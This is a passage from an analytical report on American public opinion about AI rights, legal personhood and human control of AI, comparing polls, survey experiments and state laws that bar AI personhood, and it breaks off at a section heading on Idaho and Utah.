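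Politics made a modest difference. Liberals wanted more legal protection for sentient AI than conservatives did and were more likely to say that sentient AI could include persons. The effect size implies that roughly 40% of strong liberals and 27% of strong conservatives took that view. The researchers found no significant political difference on standing. The Center Square has not published its legal-rights result by party, but these findings are some reason to expect that majorities in both parties chose "tool", with Democrats perhaps less united.

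### Whether people think AI has experiences

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola et al., 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers. In the survey, an AI with "subjective experience" meant one that has a viewpoint of its own, from which it might, for example, perceive things or feel pleasure or pain. The term is slightly broader than sentience, since a system might in principle see colours without liking or disliking anything. Only 6% of the invited researchers took part, so the expert figures are less reliable than the number of participants suggests.

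The team asked some participants how likely it was that AI had such experience at different dates. The public's median estimates were 5% for 2024, 30% for 2034 and 60% for 2100, while the researchers' were 1%, 25% and 70%. The public also gave a higher median chance that it would never happen, at 25% compared with 10% among researchers.

Participants also reported how confident they would need to be that an AI had experiences before giving it at least some moral consideration. The public's median was 67%. The typical respondent put the chance that existing AI has experiences far below that, and even the median forecast for 2100 was lower too. Most of these people could therefore call today's AI a tool without contradicting their views on AI that feels.

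To find out whether belief in experience goes with support for protection, the most useful pair of answers comes from a question about whose welfare society should protect for its own sake. The same 765 members of the public rated AI with subjective experience and AI without it:

| Whose welfare society should protect | Public: agree | Public: disagree | AI researchers: agree | AI researchers: disagree |
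|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI without subjective experience | 22% | 53% | 12% | 71% |
| AI with subjective experience | 43% | 32% | 46% | 30% |
| Businesses and organisations | 49% | 29% | 47% | 28% |
| Animals | 91% | 3% | 91% | 3% |

Describing the AI as having subjective experience roughly doubled the public's support and almost quadrupled the researchers', but neither group reached a majority. Support for such AI was close to that for businesses and far below that for animals, although participants were meant to assume it had experiences. People may not have fully accepted that premise. They may also care about things besides experience, such as whether a being is alive or could threaten them. In the same survey, 59% of the public thought AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it.

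The 22% who would protect an AI with no experience are harder to explain. Dreksler and colleagues defined welfare as a group's rights, interests or well-being, so some people may have thought of practical rights like a corporation's. Others may have answered carelessly.

The respondents were told to suppose that an AI has experiences, so their answers do not show that someone who comes to believe this about a real chatbot will want rights for it. The researchers thought it less likely than the public did that AI had experiences in 2024, yet more of them (57%, against 48%) favoured legal protection from harm for an AI that did. People can therefore disagree about whether existing AI has experiences and still agree fairly closely on how people should treat an AI that does.

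Beliefs about whether AI has experiences may also shift as AI takes on new work. Among the public, 68% thought an AI would need subjective experience to match a skilled human therapist, and 61% thought it would need this to match a fair judge. Someone who holds that view and then finds a chatbot as helpful as a therapist could conclude either that the chatbot has experiences or that therapy never required them. The second is perhaps more likely, but the people in Verasight's sample were using AI for this kind of support.

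In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 31% of the public agreed that governments should ban AI with subjective experience, and 41% disagreed. Six months later, 57% of the AIMS sample from the same website supported a ban on sentient AI. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in that time. Dreksler and colleagues counted the 28% who neither agreed nor disagreed or did not know in their total. Leaving them out raises support to about 43%, so the rest of the gap probably comes from the wording or the surrounding questions. The word "sentient" may alarm people more than "subjective experience" does, because it suggests suffering.

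### How wording changes the level of support

The surveys used different scales and sampled different kinds of people, so small differences between the rows below mean little, but the larger differences follow a pattern.

| What the question was about | What people supported | Support | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI | Rights similar to those of humans, eventually | 8% | Verasight, users of AI for emotional support, 2025 |
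| AI without subjective experience | Society protecting its welfare for its own sake | 22% | Dreksler and colleagues, 2024 |
| AI with subjective experience | Freedom to act without being under others' control | 33% | Dreksler and colleagues, 2024 |
| Sentient AI | Counting at least some of it among "persons" | 33% | Martínez and Winter, 2021 |
| Sentient AI | The right to bring a lawsuit in some cases | 35% | Martínez and Winter, 2021 |
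| AI with subjective experience | Some civil and political rights | 36% | Dreksler and colleagues, 2024 |
| Sentient AI | Legal rights | 38% | Sentience Institute, 2023 |
| AI with subjective experience | Society protecting its welfare for its own sake | 43% | Dreksler and colleagues, 2024 |
| Very advanced AI | Limited or human-like legal rights | 46% | Verasight, users of AI for emotional support, 2025 |
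| AI with subjective experience | Legal protection from harm and mistreatment | 48% | Dreksler and colleagues, 2024 |
| AI with subjective experience | Care and protection like a pet's | 55% | Dreksler and colleagues, 2024 |
| Sentient AI | Treatment with respect | 71% | Sentience Institute, 2023 |
| AI with subjective experience | Being held accountable for its actions | 77% | Dreksler and colleagues, 2024 |

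Support is highest for decent treatment and duties, and lowest for independence and equality with humans. About a third of people support each of personhood, standing and civil rights, even when respondents are told that the AI can feel.

Questions about "sentient AI" require respondents to assume that an AI can feel, which most people doubt. Someone asked only about "AI" will probably think of a chatbot or a program at work and see no one to protect, so their answer depends largely on what they think AI is. Someone asked about "sentient AI" has to say what people would owe a being that can suffer, though such a being may never exist. The same person can therefore call AI a tool and still favor some protection for sentient AI.

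Quite a few people would probably call AI a tool and still support legal rights for sentient AI. If 38% of voters support such rights and only 23% declined to call AI a tool, then at least 15% hold both views, or about one in five of those who chose "tool". Using the 48% who favour legal protection from harm instead, the share is about one in three. These figures are rough, because the earlier surveys covered all adults, not just voters, and came two or three years before Noble's poll, and the AIMS figure leaves out people with no opinion. Attitudes may also have hardened since then, which would make the overlap smaller.

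The surveys and the poll are closer on the question of control. Dreksler and colleagues asked whether an AI with subjective experience should be programmed to act on its own, without anyone else controlling it, which is nearly the reverse of the statement Noble's voters chose. Among the public, 51% disagreed and 33% agreed. About half of respondents would thus keep humans in charge of an AI even if it had subjective experience. Few of them believe today's systems have any, so one would expect a larger majority to want humans in charge of those systems.

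## Polls on human control and regulation of AI

In late September 2026, the AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, polled 2,140 US adults from a randomly recruited panel. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about eight in ten called it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that large majorities in both parties agreed, and that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too quickly. An October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and the research company Ipsos found similar concern. According to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 57% called AI bad for society, 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to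 make their own decisions without it, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, though half said AI was good for them personally.

The AP-NORC question about control did not mention rights for AI. If about 80% of adults want humans in control even when they aren't asked about rights, the words "controlled by humans" alone could account for most of Noble's 77%.

### Control and personhood in the same poll

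The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked about control and personhood separately in a poll of 1,004 likely voters on February 19 and 20, 2026. FLI's *AI Principles* (2026) gives the full wording. One question asked voters to choose between a statement that AI must stay under human control, with a dependable off-switch, and one that AI should run with more independence because speed and scale matter. Voters chose human control by 77% to 11%, with 12% not sure. The result matches Noble's figure by coincidence, but it shows that a question about control alone can draw a majority of that size.

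The same voters then rated more than thirty principles. The table adds together those who agreed or disagreed strongly and somewhat.

| Principle, in the order voters saw them | Agree | Not sure | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity must remain in control of AI | 83% | 14% | 4% |
| Operators must be able to shut down powerful AI promptly | 83% | 14% | 3% |
| Companies must not exploit children through AI that creates emotional attachment | 77% | 13% | 10% |
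| AI should identify itself as non-human and not claim experiences it lacks | 78% | 12% | 10% |
| No legal personhood for AI, and no designing AI so that it would deserve personhood | 70% | 17% | 13% |
| People should have power over their personal data | 76% | 14% | 10% |

The 2026 poll in which 77% of US voters rejected legal personhood for AI is the most direct evidence that they oppose it by name. Seventy percent of the sample agreed with the principle, 59% strongly and 11% somewhat. The principle did not mention human control, so a wish for control cannot fully explain the 77%.

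Opposition to personhood was 13 points lower than support for control, but the order of the questions probably accounts for some of that gap. Disagreement was very low at the start of the list and reached about 10% later on, even for the principle about exploiting children. Surely fewer than one voter in ten wants companies to exploit children, so some respondents must have been tired or clicking carelessly by then. Most of the 13% who disagreed with the personhood principle may therefore not have supported AI personhood. The principles closest to the one on personhood drew between 74% and 78%, and a gap of four to eight points is the fairer comparison.

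The personhood principle is flawed because it combines two ideas, and a voter could oppose personhood for AI without wanting to restrict how engineers design it. FLI also wrote the principles as positions it hoped people would endorse, and voters saw no opposing arguments.

At least 53% of the sample must have agreed with both principles, and at least 13% agreed that humanity must stay in control but did not agree to rule out personhood. If Noble's voters were similar, most of those who chose "tool" want human control and oppose AI personhood, while a sizeable minority care about control but have no firm view on legal status.

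### What people want humans to control

For many people, control means being able to reach another human. Johns Hopkins University researchers surveyed 2,122 adults and found that more than 73% wanted a legal right to deal with a real person in medicine, court, schools and benefits offices, according to The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support* (2026). Support crossed party lines and included people with the most positive views of AI. This right would belong to the patient or the defendant, so someone can strongly support it without having an opinion on whether an AI system could own property.

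People hold even stronger views on decisions about people's lives. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes an online survey of 5,154 adults between July 5 and August 1, 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let an unsupervised AI decide who gets a job, a loan, a college place or parole, or whose medical procedure comes first. Depending on the decision, 45% to 54% would not use AI at all. People were more willing to let AI assist, with 34% allowing it to help with hiring and 26% with parole. This is close to the everyday meaning of "tool", something that helps a person who is still responsible for the result. Rutgers used a nonprobability sample, so its exact percentages should be treated with the same caution as Noble's.

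Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults released on September 30, found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Respondents also supported, by 86% to 9%, requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. In addition, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Noble's phrase "controlled by humans" does not distinguish between control by a user, a company or a government, and that difference matters a great deal to someone whose main fear is other people.

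An off switch is the form of human control most closely related to legal status. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% of likely voters in the institute's June poll agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. This is indirect evidence that voters oppose giving AI the legal status of a human being, but not that they oppose an AI-run company whose human owners could still shut the system down.

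### Young voters and government by AI

One survey appears to contradict these findings. Rasmussen Reports and the Heartland Institute, which The Washington Times (2025) describes as free-market, questioned 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39 from October 31 to November 2, 2025. According to Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025), 41% would support taking power from most human lawmakers and giving an advanced AI system authority over most public policy decisions, while 49% were opposed and 10% were not sure. Thirty-six percent would let such a system determine people's rights, including speech and religious practice, and 35% would give it control of the world's largest militaries.

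These numbers can be consistent with the 77%. If people under 40 made up 30% of registered voters, for example, the 41% of them who would hand policy to an AI would be about 12% of all registered voters. Even if none of them chose the "tool" answer, they would make up only about half of the 23% who did not choose it.

The wording also encouraged support. Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2025) shows that respondents were first told that some people want AI to have more influence in society and that many Americans are unhappy with how effective officials, agencies and politicians are. The question then began "If AI continues to improve" and gave no argument against the idea. The item on militaries also gave the purpose as reducing deaths from war. Donald Kendal, who directs the Heartland centre behind the survey, interpreted young people's answers as "an AI strong man mentality", but some of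 them may only have meant that politicians do a bad job.

Heartland wanted to warn the public about this attitude, so a high figure suited its purpose. The figure could still be accurate, but other polls make it hard to accept as a settled view. In the Rutgers survey, fewer than one in ten adults would let AI make the final decision on a loan. People under 40 make up more than a third of American adults, so even if everyone who would allow this were under 40, they would be less than 30% of that age group. It would be odd for more young people to trust AI with the government than with a loan.

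The AI Policy Institute found that 74% of likely voters aged 18 to 34 wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI, compared with 86% across all ages. Young people may be more open to powerful AI.

The Christian Post's *Young adults would give AI broad gov't powers over speech, religion* reports that 55% of conservatives and 54% of people aged 25 to 29 supported AI control of policy. It is surprising that so many conservatives would replace elected lawmakers in a year when Republicans held the White House and both houses of Congress. Heartland's explanation, that young people are disillusioned with institutions, does not obviously account for this.

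A government can give an AI power without giving it legal rights or personhood. The Christian Post reports that Albania made a chatbot named Diella its minister for public procurement in September 2025. In its first address to parliament, the chatbot said it had no citizenship. Heartland's respondents who supported government by AI therefore disagreed with the part of Noble's statement about human control, but the survey did not cover whether AI should have rights.

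### Two polls on regulation, 23 points apart

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked a question about regulation very similar to Noble's. It surveyed 1,320 adults from a randomly recruited panel in June and July 2026 (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In that survey, 68% answered "too little", compared with 45% in the poll for The Center Square.

| Answer | Noble: registered voters, June 1–4 | Annenberg: adults, June 16–July 19 |
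|---|---|---|
| Too little | 45% | 68% |
| About the right amount | 23% | 22% |
| Too much | 13% | 8% |
| Not sure | 18% | 1% |
| Too little, leaving out the unsure | 56% | 69% |
| Too little, among Democrats | 53% | 80% |
| Too little, among Republicans | 37% | 58% |
| Too little, aged 18–29 | 37% | 74% |
| Too little, aged 65 and over | 55% | 70% |

The 23-point difference between the two polls is too large to be due to chance. The margin of error for that difference is about four points, based on the polls' published margins.

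Unsure respondents explain a good part of the gap between the two polls, which shrinks from 23 points to about 14 when they are left out. Noble's figure becomes 45 / (45 + 23 + 13), or about 56%, and Annenberg's becomes 68 / (68 + 22 + 8), or about 69%. This explanation assumes that the unsure would have divided in the same way as everyone else. Even if all of Noble's unsure voters had said "too little", the total would have been only 63%, below Annenberg's 68%.

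Annenberg's respondents were probably no more certain about AI policy than Noble's. In the spring wave of Annenberg's survey, 33% were not sure whether the federal government or the states should lead on regulating AI. The figure for the question about the amount of regulation was 1%, most likely because the questionnaire did not show "not sure" as a choice there.

The evidence suggests that the different populations don't explain the remaining 14 points. The polling firm Bullfinch Group questioned 2,000 adults, including 1,700 registered voters, in September 2025. According to Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), 54% of the adults and 57% of the registered voters preferred more government oversight even if it slowed AI progress. Excluding those who were unsure, both figures are about 70%. In a May 2026 Fox News poll of registered voters,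 77% thought it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation, according to *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026).

Timing does not explain the difference between the polls either. In February and March, 65% of Annenberg's respondents had already said "too little". Noble's poll fell between the two Annenberg waves, so the share saying "too little" would have had to drop sharply and recover within a few weeks.

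Wording is a more likely explanation for the gap between the polls. Annenberg asked people to judge what the government "has done" about regulating AI, while Noble appears to have asked about the amount of government regulation. People who dislike regulation in general may hesitate to say there is too little of it, yet agree that the government has been slow. But if that were the main cause, the gap should be largest among Republicans, and it was 21 points among Republicans and 27 among Democrats.

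Age provides a stronger clue, because the polls were 15 points apart among people aged 65 and over but 37 points apart among those under 30. In Noble's sample, the young were much less likely than the old to want more regulation, but in Annenberg's they were at least as likely. Other polls differ in a similar way. In the AI Policy Institute's survey of an opt-in panel, 41% of people under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. In the AP-NORC and ABC polls, which used randomly recruited panels, younger people were more worried than older people.

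The young people on opt-in panels may be unusually relaxed about AI, or unusually careless when answering questions about it. Differences between young registered voters and other young adults could also contribute. Mike Noble attributed the age gap in his poll to experience with technology, but it may partly reflect which young people join survey panels. There is now much less reason to assume that older voters were more likely than younger ones to choose the "tool" answer.

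If Noble's sample was less worried about AI than US voters overall, the 77% figure could somewhat understate opposition to legal personhood. This is uncertain, because a sample can lean one way on regulation and another on legal rights.

### Agreement across parties and pollsters

Democrats and Republicans agree unusually closely on human control of AI. The AI Policy Institute found that 88% of Democrats, 86% of independents and 83% of Republicans supported an off switch. Rutgers researchers found that between late 2024 and August 2026, confidence that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Yet 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans still wanted strict regulation. These results make it much less likely that most voters in either party favored legal personhood in Noble's poll, where 77% of all voters rejected it.

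AP-NORC recruits its panel at random and still found about eight in ten in favour of keeping AI under human control. A large majority for the control part of Noble's statement is therefore very unlikely to result from Noble's use of an opt-in panel.

Other polls provide far less evidence for the finding about legal rights. Among these surveys, only FLI's asked voters directly about personhood, and it used a one-sided statement. Polls on off switches don't measure what voters think about an AI system owning property or going to court.

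Agreement on control also doesn't show how voters would respond to a milder alternative to "tool". The alternative matters a lot, as the AI Policy Institute found when it asked about a ban on local data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI. The ban, described identically both times, had 57% support when the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% when the alternative was data centres with safety and job protections. Noble asked voters to choose between human control and an entitlement to legal rights. The same voters might have divided quite differently if the choice had been between human control alone and human control with some legal protection for AI.

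## Experiments on what changes people's answers

Experiments are a better way to find out why voters answer as they do than comparing polls, because two polls usually differ in several ways at once, such as the question, the sample and the month. In an experiment, researchers divide one sample at random, give each group a different description or piece of information, and then ask everyone the same questions. Random division makes the groups alike in age, politics and everything else, apart from small accidental differences. If their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the description or information caused the difference.

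Random division also hides the comparison from participants, since in most experiments each person sees only one version of the question. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, support for protecting AI roughly doubled when the question specified that the AI had subjective experience. But the same people rated both kinds of AI, so they could easily guess that the researchers expected two different answers.

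Researchers usually give the size of an effect in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If two groups' averages differ by 0.5 standard deviations, about 69% of the higher group are above the lower group's average.

None of the experiments below used Noble's question, so they bear on the 77% only indirectly.

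### Early studies of separate rights

*Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (Lima, Kim and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 1,270 Americans about eleven rights that AI programs or robots might have in the future. The participants were recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They answered on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). Each participant then spent about a minute and a half reading one of four randomly assigned sets of cards and answered again.

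| Right for AI or robots | Average before reading | Average after reading |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from cruel treatment | +0.17 | +0.21 |
| Free speech | −0.39 | −0.18 |
| Copyright | −0.39 | −0.25 |
| Privacy | −0.58 | −0.41 |
| Choosing its own work | −0.74 | −0.54 |
| Payment for work | −0.80 | −0.51 |
| A nationality | −0.81 | −0.51 |
| Suing and being sued | −0.83 | −0.55 |
| Making contracts | −0.86 | −0.57 |
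| Life | −0.96 | −0.67 |
| Holding assets | −0.98 | −0.66 |

On average, respondents supported only protection from cruelty. Holding assets, making contracts and going to court were among the least popular rights, though an AI would need these parts of personhood to trade or to pay for damage.

The cards were meant to correct mistaken beliefs about legal persons. The most effective set gave examples of non-human legal persons, such as corporations and the Whanganui River, and raised support by an average of 0.41 points, or 0.44 standard deviations. Cards explaining that the law does not reserve personhood for humans raised it by 0.28 standard deviations. The effects were much smaller for cards about scholars' disagreement over what qualifies something as a legal person, and for cards about women, enslaved people and children who had fewer rights than other humans.

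The study had no control group that answered twice without reading anything. Some participants may therefore have changed their answers because they guessed what the researchers hoped to see. Lima and colleagues thought this unlikely because opinion moved in the same direction on nearly every right, but people trying to be helpful would produce the same pattern. The difference between the most and least effective cards, 0.28 points on a scale four points long, is safer evidence because participants were assigned cards at random.

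About 17% of the people who had opposed rights overall came to favour them, but none of the ten unpopular rights came to have support on average. The examples of non-human legal persons raised the score for suing and being sued by 0.60 points, one of the largest changes in the study, but it remained negative, at roughly −0.2.

Wording also affected people's answers. Support for protecting robots from cruelty was at least 0.39 standard deviations lower when the statement gave robots a "right" against it than when the idea was worded another way. People accepted contracts more readily when the statement was that valid contracts could have robots as parties, which gives the robot no obvious privilege. Noble's phrase about legal rights may therefore have put off some voters who would accept the protection itself. But naming the right explicitly raised support for copyright and for payment. The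 least popular wording of a right to life was that no one should be able to turn off or kill the machine, which fits the large majorities for off switches in later polls.

De Graaf and colleagues surveyed 439 people for *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* (2022). They listed twenty rights, adapted from human, animal and corporate rights, and twenty-one possible reasons for granting them. People were more willing to grant robots the right to energy and software updates than the right to vote or own property. They were also more willing to grant rights if they believed that robots could think and feel, or would one day be able to.

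This was a survey, not an experiment, so it can't show whether believing that robots will have feelings leads people to favour rights for them. Some people may instead be fond of robots already and credit them with feelings for that reason. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to choose what each participant reads about the machine.

### How a conjoint experiment works

A conjoint experiment tests many features at once by asking participants to choose between two imaginary things whose features vary at random. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024) reported a conjoint experiment with 1,163 Americans. Each person saw thirteen pairs of "artificial beings" and said which one in each pair it would be more morally wrong to harm. The beings varied on eleven features, and each person saw seven of them.

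The table shows one of these choices. The last column gives the study's estimate of how much each difference changes Being 2's chance of winning, in percentage points.

| Feature | Being 1 | Being 2 | Effect on Being 2's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts without human control | To a great extent | To a great extent | 0 |
| Uses intelligence | Somewhat | Somewhat | 0 |
| Acts on moral judgments | Not at all | Somewhat | +11.3 |
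| Cooperates with humans | To a great extent | Somewhat | −7.7 |
| Has a complex program | Somewhat | Not at all | −5.5 |
| Purpose | Subject of scientific experiments | Social companionship | +8.2 |
| Body | Robot-like | Human-like | +9.3 |

A single answer reveals very little. Somebody who picks Being 2 may have been thinking of its human body, its conscience or its companionship. But the thirteen choices of 1,163 people contain 30,238 descriptions of beings, and about 19,000 of them mention any given feature. To find the effect of moral judgment, the researchers in essence sort those descriptions by level and compare how often people chose each kind:

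effect = share chosen at one level − share chosen at the lowest level

Half of all the beings had to be chosen, and the three levels of moral judgment were equally common. The published estimates therefore imply that people chose about 38% of the beings with no moral judgment, 50% of those with some and 62% of those with a great deal. Having a great deal of moral judgment rather than none raised a being's chance of being chosen by 24 points. Other features, such as a human body or companionship, don't distort this figure because random assignment spread them evenly across the three groups.

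In the example, the effects total 15.6 points in favour of Being 2. If the effects simply add to a starting chance of 50%, about 66% of people should choose it.

Moral judgment had the largest effect. Expressing emotions to a great extent added 22 points, recognising them 18, cooperating with humans 18 and having a human-like body 16. Ladak and colleagues suspect that people see AI as a threat and so reserve most of their concern for well-intentioned AIs. An AI made for companionship was ten points more likely to be chosen than one that worked for a business, which is closer to what most people think of as a tool. Independence from human control added 11 points, even though polls find that most Americans want humans to keep control.

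These figures rank AIs against one another but do not measure how many people would protect any of them, because participants could not answer "neither". Someone who saw nothing wrong with smashing any of the robots on the list still had to make thirteen choices.

### Reading that an AI can feel or act on its own

The most useful recent work measures attitudes directly. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 2,702 American adults, with predictions and methods registered in advance. All participants read about Corion, an imaginary AI office assistant that does calculations and looks things up.

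In the first experiment, half of the 254 participants read that Corion could switch itself on and set its own goals. In their version, a cool breeze prompted Corion to turn on, give up its calculations and read about wind and heat. The other half read that Corion could do nothing until somebody turned it on. The second experiment, with 256 people, varied what Corion felt. Half read that it took intense pleasure in the breeze, and the other half read that it did not notice the breeze. All participants then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime.

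People largely accepted what they read. On a scale from 0 to 100, one group rated Corion's independence at 12 on average and the other at 75. The average ratings of its ability to feel were 6 and 69. The researchers then asked about robots and AIs in general, for example whether they deserve respect and whether considerations of fairness apply to them. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

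| What people were rating | Corion acts on its own (first experiment) | Corion can feel (second experiment) | Result in the two later experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much of a mind Corion has | 1.47 | 2.14 | Both descriptions raised it |
| Whether AIs deserve decent treatment | 0.44 | 0.24, possibly chance | Both descriptions raised it |
| Whether fairness applies to AIs | 0.33 | 0.26 | Feeling raised it both times, independence clearly only once |
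| Whether AI may harm people | 0.28 | 0.32 | Only independence raised it |
| Support for bans on advanced AI | 0.12, possibly chance | 0.30 | No consistent effect |

The two later experiments, with 741 and 1,451 people, described Corion as having both abilities, only one or neither. In the larger experiment, the description of feeling explained 49% of the differences in how much mind people saw in Corion, leaving aside the effect of the other description. It explained only 2% of the differences in how people thought AIs should be treated, so changing beliefs about the machine had only a weak effect on moral attitudes.

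This result gives reason to doubt that voters will embrace AI personhood once they believe that AI can feel. But an effect was hard to detect, because Pauketat and colleagues described a single assistant, Corion, and then asked about all robots and AIs. A participant could reasonably think that Corion deserved kindness and that a spam filter did not. Questions about how to treat Corion might have shown a larger effect.

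In the largest experiment, concern for AIs was lowest when Corion could neither feel nor act on its own. It was higher, by about the same amount, when Corion could feel, act on its own, or do both. Either ability seems to be enough for people to take a machine's treatment seriously, and having both adds little.

Feeling and independence differed more in their effects on fear. In all three experiments that tested it, people who read about an independent Corion saw AI as more harmful. Reading about a Corion with feelings had that effect only in the second experiment, when participants had no information about whether Corion was under control. The researchers suggest that people assume a machine with feelings also has a will of its own, and that this assumption causes the fear. Their results partly support this, because describing Corion as having feelings also made people rate it as much more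 independent.

### Emotional bonds, experts and money

Millions of people now talk to chatbots that express sympathy and remember their troubles. Reading about Corion for two minutes is nothing like this, so companion chatbots might change minds in ways that short descriptions cannot. Some users respond to these chatbots as though the chatbots could be hurt. Ladak and colleagues cite a study in which users of the companion app Replika felt guilty about causing their chatbot's "death" by deleting the app.

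*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with a companion chatbot or to play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. Random assignment matters here because people who choose a companion chatbot may already be unusually sympathetic to machines. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships. People who wanted company more attributed more human qualities to the chatbot, and those who did so reported a greater influence on their dealings with friends and family.

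The study was about social life, so it doesn't directly address rights. It does suggest that three and a half hours with a chatbot affect people very differently, depending largely on what they want from it. It is still unclear whether months of daily conversation make someone less likely to call AI a tool.

An imagined relationship does seem to have some effect. *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* describes five preregistered experiments in which 3,455 people pictured meeting future AI systems that looked and behaved exactly like humans. Participants rated the AI as more conscious when they formed an emotional connection with it, when experts said it was conscious, when it had a body, and when it reproduced a person's brain exactly in software. But ratings started very low, with participants on average judging even the most advanced AI to be about as conscious as an ant and far less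 conscious than a chimpanzee.

The effect of expert opinion may matter most in politics, because experts can speak to the whole public at once. Some already take the idea of digital minds seriously. In PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds?*, an interview with the researcher Lucius Caviola, the interviewer summarises a forecast in which specialists gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that somebody will create them. Saying that a particular chatbot is conscious would be far more contentious than these forecasts about what could exist one day, and other experts would surely dispute it in public.

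People sometimes act more kindly towards AI than their stated beliefs would suggest. *Moral Concern for AI* describes a game in which 498 Americans interacted with GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot, over three rounds. In each round, they could either harm it for a small cash bonus or spare it. The chatbot vividly simulated suffering when harmed and thanked them when spared. Most doubted that AIs can suffer, yet participants harmed it in an average of 1.4 of the three rounds and became less willing to do so as the game went on.

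So more than half the time, people gave up real money to spare a machine they mostly believed could feel nothing. Some may have wanted to avoid reading a distressing message, as people look away from cruelty in a fictional film. Either way, the result shows that someone could sincerely call AI a tool and still dislike seeing it mistreated. Women and older people were the most reluctant to cause harm. In the study by Lima and colleagues, by contrast, people over 34 were more opposed to rights than younger people, which also suggests that kindness towards AI and support for its rights are separate.

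### How far the 77% could move

In the first two Corion experiments, attitudes to the treatment of AIs moved by between 0.24 and 0.44 standard deviations. If voters' views on AI follow a bell curve, with the 77% who chose "tool" on one side of a cutoff, then a shift of that size towards concern for AI among all voters would leave roughly 62% to 69% on the "tool" side. Reducing that share to 50% would take a shift of about 0.74 standard deviations, larger than any set of facts about Corion or legal persons produced on questions of treatment or rights.

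The study of separate rights suggests a similar number. About one in six opponents of rights changed sides after reading the cards. If the same fraction of voters who chose "tool" changed sides, the share choosing it would fall from 77% to about 64%. This estimate doesn't count anyone who moved the other way.

Both estimates are probably too high for ordinary news or conversation. Participants in the Corion experiments read, as plain fact, that the AI could feel, while voters would hear a company or a campaigner claim this and a rival deny it. The cards on legal persons also gave only one side of the argument. Lima and colleagues acknowledge this and say that future work should test opposing ideas, such as the possible threats from giving AI rights. A voter who learned that corporations are legal persons, and then heard that a company might use an AI person to escape its debts, could well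 return to their original view.

Noble's question also mentioned human control, which could raise the 77%. A voter who learns that AI agents set their own goals may become both more concerned about how people treat them and more afraid of them, and that fear makes "controlled by humans" an attractive answer. In the Corion experiments, people who thought AI more harmful were also much more likely to favour bans on advanced AI. Evidence that an AI can feel would be more likely to lower the figure than evidence that it sets its own goals, unless people also took it as a sign that the AI was escaping control.

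The word "always" may also leave room for answers to change. *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences* reports that people attributed more emotional capacity to future AIs than to current ones, and valued them more as beings that feel. Some voters who chose "tool" might therefore hesitate if the question described an AI from much further in the future.

Nobody knows how long any of these changes last. Participants in the card and Corion studies answered only minutes after reading the information. Such effects often fade, though repeated experience could also strengthen them.

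The samples are another weakness. Ladak's conjoint experiment and the Corion experiments both used Prolific, whose users show less moral concern for AI than other Americans and, Pauketat and colleagues found, also see lower risks in it. Random assignment still makes the groups within such a study comparable, but the same description might change other Americans' answers more or less. Lima and colleagues repeated their study with 164 people chosen to match the country on gender, age and region. The new group ranked the eleven rights in much the same order, but it was too small to estimate precisely how much the cards would change the wider public's answers.

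## What legislatures and courts have decided

Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed laws against AI personhood, and no state has passed one in favour of it. These votes are a different kind of evidence from a poll, because legislators vote on a complete text, usually after hearings, while poll respondents choose an answer in seconds. But legislators also respond to party leaders, industries and campaigners, and a bill can cover several subjects, so a vote on it may reveal little about what anyone thinks of AI.

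| State | Became law | Effect on AI | What else it covers | Final votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | March 2022 | Forbids granting it personhood | Nature, animals, objects | House 50–17, Senate 30–5 |
| North Dakota | April 2023 | Leaves it out of the word "person" in state statutes | Nature, animals, objects | House 85–5 |
| Utah | March 2024 | Forbids any state or local body to grant it personhood or recognise it as a person | Water, land, weather, plants, animals and more | House 58–11, Senate 19–6 |
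| Tennessee | April 2026 | Leaves it out of the word "person" in state statutes | Algorithms, software, hardware, machines | House 93–2, Senate 26–6 |

### Idaho and Utah

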